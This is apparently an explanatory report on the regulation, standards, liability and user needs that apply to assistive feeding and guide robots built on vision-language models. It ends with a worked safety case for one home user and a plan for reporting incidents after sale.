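- an assessment of its benefits and risks

For example, a maker might plan to retrain its food detector on new dishes and release the result only if it misses no allergen in a fixed test set. If the FDA authorised the plan, the maker could make that change without a new submission. Unlike guidance, an authorised plan binds the maker, since a change outside it may need fresh review. A maker whose device is exempt from submission can't use such a plan, because the FDA authorises these plans as part of a marketing submission.

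The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees home robots that aren't medical devices, but it doesn't approve them before sale. A company must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, normally within 24 hours of obtaining the information, and the agency can seek a recall. Someone who relies on a humanoid at mealtimes therefore gets most of this protection only after something has gone wrong.

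### What the standards ask a maker to show

Standards from bodies such as ISO are voluntary until a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory. In the EU, a maker that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. It may use another method, but must then prove that the method meets those requirements. American law sometimes makes a standard compulsory. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, a quality-management standard, which makes it binding on most medical-device makers.

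ISO 14971 sets out a risk management process for medical devices. The maker defines the intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It then reduces the risks through, in order of preference, design, protective measures and warnings. For a robot that serves hot soup, that order would favour limiting the serving temperature over putting a warning in the manual. The maker also has to judge the remaining risk and revise the analysis when users send in reports.

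The current edition of ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots outside medicine. ISO's catalogue entry for the second edition, *Robotics*, listed it in mid-2026 as a final draft awaiting approval. The new edition covers service robots for personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact with people. It also excludes medical applications, so it would suit a humanoid better than a feeding arm sold as a medical device. For the arm, a maker might look to IEC 80601-2-78, which covers medical robots that help people with impaired movement.

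Standards for AI in safety functions are less developed. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI methods by whether they can be assessed under existing safety standards, and describes ways to contain those that can't. It offers guidance but sets no requirements, and ISO and IEC have been working on a specification to follow it. A VLM would be difficult to assess because existing safety standards assume that engineers can specify what a function should do and trace how the software does it.

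The standards supporting the AI Act are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so makers don't yet have harmonised tests for the accuracy or robustness of a robot's VLM.

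### No legal limit on wrong answers

None of these laws sets a maximum error rate for a VLM in an assistive robot. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires the provider to declare that level in the instructions. ISO 14971 requires the maker to set its own level of acceptable risk. A feeding arm that picks the wrong food once in 100 bites is therefore not automatically legal or illegal.

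This flexibility is reasonable up to a point, since some errors do far more harm than others. But it also lets two makers choose very different limits for the same hazard, and for a Class I device, no notified body would compare those limits before the sale.

Engineers have numerical targets for control systems that perform safety functions. Under ISO 13849-1, a widely used machinery standard, "performance level d" allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. An arm that works three hours a day would take about 913 years to reach a million hours.

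Suppose a VLM checked whether the user was ready before each of 90 bites, spread over three hours of feeding a day, and wrongly output "yes" for 1% of them. It would make 0.3 dangerous errors per hour of feeding, which is 300,000 times the upper limit for performance level d. The comparison is rough because the limit mainly concerns component failures, and the standard addresses design mistakes through requirements for development and testing. It still shows why a VLM is a poor choice for a robot's final safeguard.

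### When another company supplies and changes the model

If a small company builds a feeding arm around a VLM on another company's servers, the arm's maker must still satisfy regulators, even if the supplier replaces the model overnight. The Medical Device Regulation requires the maker to control its suppliers through its quality system and to keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after the last unit goes on sale. It can't excuse gaps in that documentation by saying that the model's developer keeps its test results secret.

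If the arm is in Class IIa, and therefore high-risk, the AI Act will give its maker some leverage over suppliers from August 2028. The maker and each supplier will need a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The European Union also strengthened a related duty in the Omnibus. When one company turns another's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A supplier might try to do this in its terms of use, much as Be My AI's terms rule out use as a mobility aid.

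The high-risk rules give the maker of a Class I arm neither right. Providers of general-purpose models must give some documentation to companies that build on them, but it is unlikely to include details such as the error rate for mashed potato in dim light. The maker has to negotiate with the provider for anything more, or measure it itself.

The laws also define an important change in different ways:

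| Rule | Change that triggers new duties |
|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A change that the first assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose |
| Machinery Regulation | An unplanned physical or digital change that creates a hazard or raises a risk, and so calls for new protective measures |
| FDA, devices that need a 510(k) | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use |
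| Cyber Resilience Act | A change that affects cybersecurity or alters the intended purpose |

All these criteria depend partly on a change's effects, which the maker can't know until it has tested the new model. The maker therefore needs notice of every update and time to test it. An advance plan helps only if the maker can describe the changes it expects, and a plan to accept whatever the supplier releases next doesn't do that.

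The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products but exempts medical devices. Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?* explains that remote processing counts as part of the product if the manufacturer develops it or is responsible for its development. A humanoid maker's own cloud software would count, but a general-purpose VLM that the maker rents might not, even if the robot can't work without it.

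The Omnibus also allows a maker that sells the first unit of a high-risk robot model before 2 August 2028 to keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties. A significant change to the design ends that exemption, so a maker might hesitate to replace a VLM with known faults. However, the Act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification, so minor corrections should not end the exemption.

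### Who pays after an injury

Safety laws set conditions for selling the robot, while the revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, deals with compensation. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

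If an overnight update makes the arm mislabel a sauce and the user has an allergic reaction, the arm's maker can be liable, and so can the model's supplier, as the maker of a defective component. If the update was within the control of the arm's maker, that maker can't avoid liability merely because the arm was safe when it left the factory. An update counts as within its control if it authorised the supplier to provide the update or consented to the supplier doing so.

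Without the company's evidence, an injured person could find it nearly impossible to prove that a VLM caused the injury. The directive lets courts order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be right. The company can try to rebut the presumption. These rules give makers a practical reason to log camera images and the model version used, even where no safety law requires it.

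A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the specific needs of its intended users. A fork that most adults could push away may be defective if the maker sells it to people who can't move their arms. Under the directive, people can be compensated for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a meal that goes cold or the independence they lose when the robot stops working.

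American product liability is mostly state law, so the outcome of a lawsuit can depend on where the injury happened. FDA review doesn't guarantee that the maker will win, and an exempt device hasn't had that review.

### Arguments about the burden

Makers object mainly to proving the same thing twice. Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the European Parliament took up industry's case and tried to exempt all regulated products from the AI Act, arguing that these sectors are already heavily regulated and that another layer would add duplication and cost. The final deal made this change only for machinery. For medical devices, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing rules already give equivalent protection, and smaller companies may use simplified documentation.

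The argument that newer rules duplicate older ones is strongest for a fork's breaking force, which medical and machinery rules already cover. It is weaker for a VLM's training data or its errors with particular groups of users, because the older laws have few specific requirements for these. A small robot company could also spend more on paperwork than on tests with disabled people, but simplifying the documentation addresses that better than removing the duty to test.

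During negotiations over the AI Act, the European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people's organisations across Europe, argued that accessibility requirements should cover all AI systems. The final Act makes them compulsory only for high-risk systems and encourages voluntary codes for the rest. A Class I feeding arm can therefore fall outside the Act's accessibility requirements, even though it is designed for disabled people.

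Testing for unequal treatment also requires sensitive data. The Omnibus allows, but doesn't require, providers of systems that aren't high-risk to process such data, including health data, when strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. Caroli reports that civil society groups opposed this wider permission because of its possible effect on fundamental rights. A user with a speech impairment could benefit if a maker measured how often its robot misunderstood people like them, but they would have to trust the company with recordings that reveal their disability.

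Too much regulation can also keep useful equipment from people. The Hearing Loss Association of America supported a new category of non-prescription hearing aids for adults, partly because getting hearing aids by prescription was expensive. The FDA created the category in 2022, with limits on maximum sound output and other features. A similar category for feeding arms would need limits on force, speed and temperature, but these would not address what happens when the VLM misidentifies the food.

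## What would users need before relying on the robot?

A robot can meet every legal requirement and still leave its user unable to stop it, question it or get it repaired. Researchers have asked blind people, people with paralysis, carers and therapists what they would want from an assistive robot, often in interviews after a short trial. Most had never depended on one, and in several trials a person supplied part of the robot's behaviour.

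### A way to stop the robot and take over

*Beyond Omakase* (2025) reports interviews with 14 blind people, followed by a study in which 13 blind people walked through a museum with a guide robot that steered itself. Participants could simply follow the robot, ask it what was happening, or give it commands. Given what the robot could do, nine of the 13 were willing just to follow it, but all 13 also wanted to ask questions and give commands. Their judgments of the robot were based on answers from a person, because an experimenter walking behind them answered for it.

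*Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (Kim, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports a Wizard-of-Oz study in which 15 cane users and three guide-dog users walked with a four-legged robot. Participants rated simple commands such as "left" and "stop" 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness. They rated naming a final destination 4.7, and some worried that the robot would take them to the wrong branch of Starbucks.

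Participants disagreed about how the robot should respond to a pull on the handle. Of the 12 with a preference, nine wanted it to yield less, because a yielding robot felt less reliable as a guide. Three liked a way of walking that let them hold the robot back, for example when a door was closing. A robot that yields less but has a stop button on the handle might suit both groups. *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022) describes a handle with buttons for speed and direction, which its designers added after interviewing guide-dog handlers and trainers.

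A feeding robot's stop control has to suit the user's body. In *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021), six non-disabled people kept the stop button in their hands or on a side table, where someone with paralysis might not be able to press it. Nanavati and colleagues let people run the robot from any device with a browser, using the switches or voice control they already had, and pause or redirect it at any time. One of their co-authors with quadriplegia was willing to adjust to a robot's behavior to have this control, saying, "I can learn to adapt to it, but it would be me feeding me".

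### Reasons, doubts and known limits

People who can't see why a robot has stopped want it to tell them. In the museum, when people were standing in the robot's way, 89% of the times participants switched out of following mode, they did so to ask a question rather than give a command. One participant said zigzagging wouldn't cause anxiety if the robot explained that it was avoiding a crowd. Kim and colleagues' participants also rated the robot dog against their usual aid, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). The average rating was +0.67 when the robot was silent and +1.48 when it spoke.

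Zandi and colleagues list five communication rules for a model that describes surroundings to blind people:

- state visual facts without speculating
- learn early on how the user likes to communicate
- leave out background that doesn't matter for the task
- say when a picture is too dark, blurred or ambiguous to answer from
- hand over to a person when the task is beyond the model

These rules come from the phone-app diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, which proposes nine behaviours. The shorter list omits giving a best guess with a caveat, which some of the app's users had asked for. One wanted it to begin an uncertain answer with "I can't be too sure, but based on what I see, this is probably...". That is useful for the colour of a shirt, but a guess about whether the pavement ends could lead to a fall, so a guide robot needs the stricter rule for anything the user might walk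 into or off.

A caveat also has to suggest something the user can do. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues give the example of an app that says a cake appears to be chocolate and tells the user to check for allergens on the label, which a blind person may be unable to read. Their other example, telling the user to check fruit by softness and smell, is much better.

Two of the nine behaviours, handing over to other help and warning about private information in a picture, come from earlier research rather than from the diary study's findings.

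In *Trust in Vision-Language Models*, Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) studied how people decide whether to trust a model's answers. In December 2024 they held a workshop with eight students and staff at a Berlin university, chosen for their software and design skills rather than for being disabled or using robots. One person in each pair wore a blindfold, listened to a description of a video and answered questions about it. GPT-4o answered from the same description, while Video-LLaMA, a small model, was given the video.

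The blindfolded people and GPT-4o each got 75% right. Video-LLaMA got between 8% and 33%, depending on the type of question. Participants distrusted Video-LLaMA so much that they suggested removing it from the exercise, but they found GPT-4o's answers "more believable" even when wrong. The two models had different inputs, so we can't tell from the workshop which one deserved more trust.

Participants also wanted to use a model before rating their trust in it on a scale from 0 to 100. Robot buyers could reasonably ask for a similar trial before committing. The trial should include tasks that the robot often fails, with someone there to help, because a user who has seen only successes can't learn its limits.

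### Training, repair and human backup

One museum participant compared learning to use the robot to training with a guide dog, and said that deciding when to rely on the robot is "part of walking ability". Participants in *Beyond Omakase* had a training session before their walk, but some still asked people in a queue to move aside, not realising it was a queue. Another participant expected to give more commands and follow less as their skill grew, so users would probably need more than an introduction on delivery day.

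A passer-by can serve as human backup. One participant wanted the robot to admit when it was stuck and suggest asking the person behind them. This doesn't work in an empty corridor, and Kim and colleagues' participants suggested that the robot should be able to call the emergency services. With a feeding robot, the backup has to be closer. In all of Park and colleagues' trials, an experimenter stood by with a stop button. At home, a carer would have to do this, if one is present.

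Kim and colleagues' participants also asked for long battery life, weather resistance, manageable maintenance, low-battery warnings, reports from the robot's self-checks and an affordable price. Their published suggestions don't include compensation or notice of software updates, perhaps because they had only one session with a borrowed robot. Someone who relies on a robot for every meal would need both. A useful notice would arrive before the meal, in a form the user can read or hear, and explain what had changed, what the maker had retested and how to postpone the update.

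Repair matters more as the user depends more on the robot. Nanavati and colleagues put the cost of their research system at about $50,000 and of the commercial Obi at $8,625, so few households will own a spare. Since liability law doesn't compensate users for lost independence, a contract that promises a quick repair and a replacement robot in the meantime would help more than a legal claim afterwards. Users also need to keep enough paid care that they can still eat when the robot is broken.

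Carers and therapists have had less say in this research. *A Community-Centered Design Framework* studied five possible care recipients and five caregivers in an assisted-living community, and interviewed 15 experts, including occupational therapists. It concludes that a meal is much more than the delivery of food, and that designers should treat a feeding robot as part of a service involving other people. In *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), occupational therapists and four care home residents compared a new utensil with the ordinary spoon on an Obi. Such comparisons are a practical way to involve both groups before a design is final.

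There is even less evidence from disability organisations. The European Disability Forum called for legal accessibility rules covering all AI, but that call did not address what a particular robot should do. Zandi and colleagues describe one study of navigation glasses in which a disabled persons' federation approved the recruitment plan, but this approval was not an endorsement of the glasses.

### When people need different things

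Each confirmation gives the user a chance to catch a mistake but takes time. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), people discussing home automation in general disagreed about how much it should do unasked. Some preferred manual control because the system might misinterpret them, while others welcomed help they hadn't requested. One said that if a command took too long, they would give up and do the job themselves, an option a disabled user may not have.

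If a feeding robot asked for three confirmations per bite, and each took 5 seconds, they would add seven and a half minutes to a 30-bite meal. They would add half an hour for someone who needs 20 seconds to operate a switch. That person has the most reason to want fewer confirmations, but is also the slowest to correct a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to let users turn off confirmations about which food comes next, but still require a signal from them, in whatever form they can give, before the fork enters the mouth.

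Kim and colleagues' participants all gave the top score to warnings about obstacles and wet floors, but two gave the lowest score to announcements such as "Going forward". One of the two could already feel the direction through the harness. This supports making routine announcements optional and leaving hazard warnings on. However, nobody in the study experienced weeks of false warnings, which might have changed their minds.

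They disagreed about noise too. The four who also had hearing impairments wanted the robot as quiet as possible so they could concentrate on their surroundings, while some others wanted to hear where it was.

Settings can resolve most disagreements between users, but not conflicts with the people around them. Zandi and colleagues cite a survey of 128 visually impaired people and 136 sighted bystanders about cameras worn by blind people. The visually impaired people wanted to know about others' expressions, gestures and activities, the information bystanders were least willing to share. Processing the pictures on the robot would keep them off a company's servers, but the robot would still describe strangers' faces to its user.

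### How much risk is acceptable?

According to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), users in an earlier study considered a feeding robot successful if it picked up about 80% of bites. That allows about six misses in a 30-bite meal, which is tolerable because the food stays on the plate. For errors that can injure someone, the acceptable rate depends partly on what the person would use instead of the robot.

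A white cane detects a step down by touch but misses hanging signs at head height. Zandi and colleagues mention a sensor belt that detected 67% of drop-offs. Someone who replaced their cane with the belt would get no warning of about one drop-off in three. If they kept using the cane, the belt could add to its protection. An error rate that is acceptable in an additional aid can therefore be unacceptable in a replacement.

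The obvious comparison for a guide robot is a guide dog. *GuideNav* (2025) tested its robot with a standard guide-dog evaluation, in which one professional trainer was the blindfolded user and another was the evaluator. This is a sensible benchmark, but a robot that passes can still fail in ways that no dog would, such as losing power halfway across a road. For many blind people, though, a dog isn't a realistic alternative. One American school spends about $60,000 to breed, raise and train each dog, and although the school covers the cost, the expense limits how many dogs are available.

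The usual alternative to a feeding robot is a human carer, who can see a cough coming but may also be rushed. The feeding trials compared users' ratings of robots and carers, not their accident rates. Suppose carers cause one injury in 5,000 meals. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's injury rate is no higher, its maker would need 14,978 meals without an injury. At three meals a day, that would take almost 14 years in one home, or about five and a half months in 30 homes.

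The strongest case for accepting less proof is that some people's only alternative is no help at all. One of Nanavati's co-authors recalled a long period when he would let only his mother feed him and would otherwise "just not eat". Delay harms people like him, but incident reports don't record skipped meals. Other adults take risks for independence, and it is patronising to refuse disabled adults the same choice.

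People can choose a risk only if somebody has measured it. Of the 22 navigation systems that Zandi and colleagues compared, only five had reported tests with people confirmed to be blind or to have low vision, and about a quarter of the participants in those five studies were blindfolded sighted people. None of the 108 studies in their full collection specified what the system guarantees when it fails. It is also dangerous to judge a robot against having no help at all. People often lack help because nobody pays for it, and a maker shouldn't be allowed a lower safety standard because its customers have been neglected.

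Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different tests. Measuring the fork's force and checking the stop button take days, so the harm from delay can't justify skipping them. Proving that an injury is rare takes thousands of meals, and an informed user could reasonably start before then, with supervision at first and their usual care still available.

### A safety case for one home

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That use might be helping a woman with a spinal cord injury eat dinner at home with a wheelchair-mounted arm. A VLM identifies the foods and chooses how to pick them up. The woman can speak, turn her head and press a button with her cheek, and she swallows normally.

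The claim is that the robot will injure her at fewer than one dinner in 1,000, which for daily dinners means less than once in 2.7 years on average. It applies only under these conditions:

- She is awake and upright in her own wheelchair, and has tested the stop button before the meal.
- A carer has cut up the food, checked its ingredients and temperature, and stays within earshot.
- The maker has tested the robot with every food on the plate.
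- The camera mounting, fork, software and VLM version are the ones the maker tested.

| Hazard | Safeguard | Evidence required | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fork pushes into her face | The arm stops at a force of 1 newton near the face, and the fork breaks away | Force-gauge tests on the installed arm | A light touch could still injure an eye |
| The fork arrives as she coughs or turns | She starts each delivery and can stop it | Stop tests from every position she sits in | She may be unable to press the button while coughing |
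| Choking | Small pieces, a slow pace and a carer trained to respond | A clinician's swallowing assessment and supervised meals | The robot can't confirm that she has swallowed |
| An allergen or a scald | The carer checks the meal before serving it | A completed checklist for each dinner | A guest may add something to her plate |
| The power fails | Brakes hold the arm, and the fork detaches | Deliberate power cuts with a dummy head | The fork may be in her mouth at the time |
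| The supplier changes the VLM | The robot refuses to start with an untested version | A trial start with the wrong version | The supplier may withdraw the tested version |

The 1-newton limit, roughly the weight of 100 grams, comes from Nanavati and colleagues' robot. Their software checks the safety equipment 60 times a second and stops the arm if half a second passes without an all-clear message. Even at 2 centimetres a second, the fork could travel 1 centimetre in that time, so the safety case needs a speed limit near the face as well as a force limit.

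The stop button needs two kinds of evidence. A machine that presses it every 10 seconds could complete 2,995 presses in a little over eight hours. If none failed, the test would support a failure rate below one in 1,000. But only the woman can show that her cheek reaches the button when she is tired or leaning to one side.

The user's own dinners can't prove the overall safety claim, because thirty dinners without an injury would only support an injury rate below about 9.5% per meal. Most of the evidence has to come from about 3,000 injury-free meals eaten by people with similar impairments in other homes. Her first month is still worth supervising, because it shows whether the safety case's conditions are realistic in her home. If her carer regularly goes out during dinner, for example, the safety case doesn't apply there.

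Approval should end immediately if the robot injures her, the fork touches the area around her eyes, the stop button fails, or the robot serves food that is too hot or that she is allergic to. It should also end if she develops trouble swallowing or can no longer press the button, even if the robot is working correctly. Robot-fed meals should resume only after somebody has found the cause and repeated the affected tests. An occupational therapist who doesn't work for the maker could decide with her whether to resume, since the maker has a financial interest in the decision. She should also be free to stop using the robot at any time without losing her carer's help.

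### Reporting and monitoring after the sale

Legal duties to report serious incidents won't cover most of the smaller problems that come before an injury. The robot could offer a "something went wrong" command, by voice or switch, that saves the last minute of camera images and the software version. Reports should also include near misses and times when a carer had to step in. To work out how often problems occur, the maker also needs to know how many meals people have eaten with the robot.

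Suppose 200 homes each use the robot for 90 meals a month, and one meal in 10,000 normally leads to a minor injury. The maker can expect 1.8 injuries a month and might investigate any month with six or more. If injuries are independent, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 1% of months. If an update raised the rate to one in 2,000, the expected number would be nine, and the maker would have an 88% chance of detecting the change in its first month. That chance would fall to 30% if users reported only half of the injuries. A single serious injury should trigger an investigation.

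Easy reporting therefore makes the robot safer, but the saved images may show carers, guests or private letters. The robot could store these images in the home and send them only after the user agrees. It could also blur any faces the investigation doesn't need.

Users also can't report errors they don't notice. To find these, the maker would have to check a random sample of descriptions against the camera images, with the user's consent, as Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did with the photographs in their diary study.
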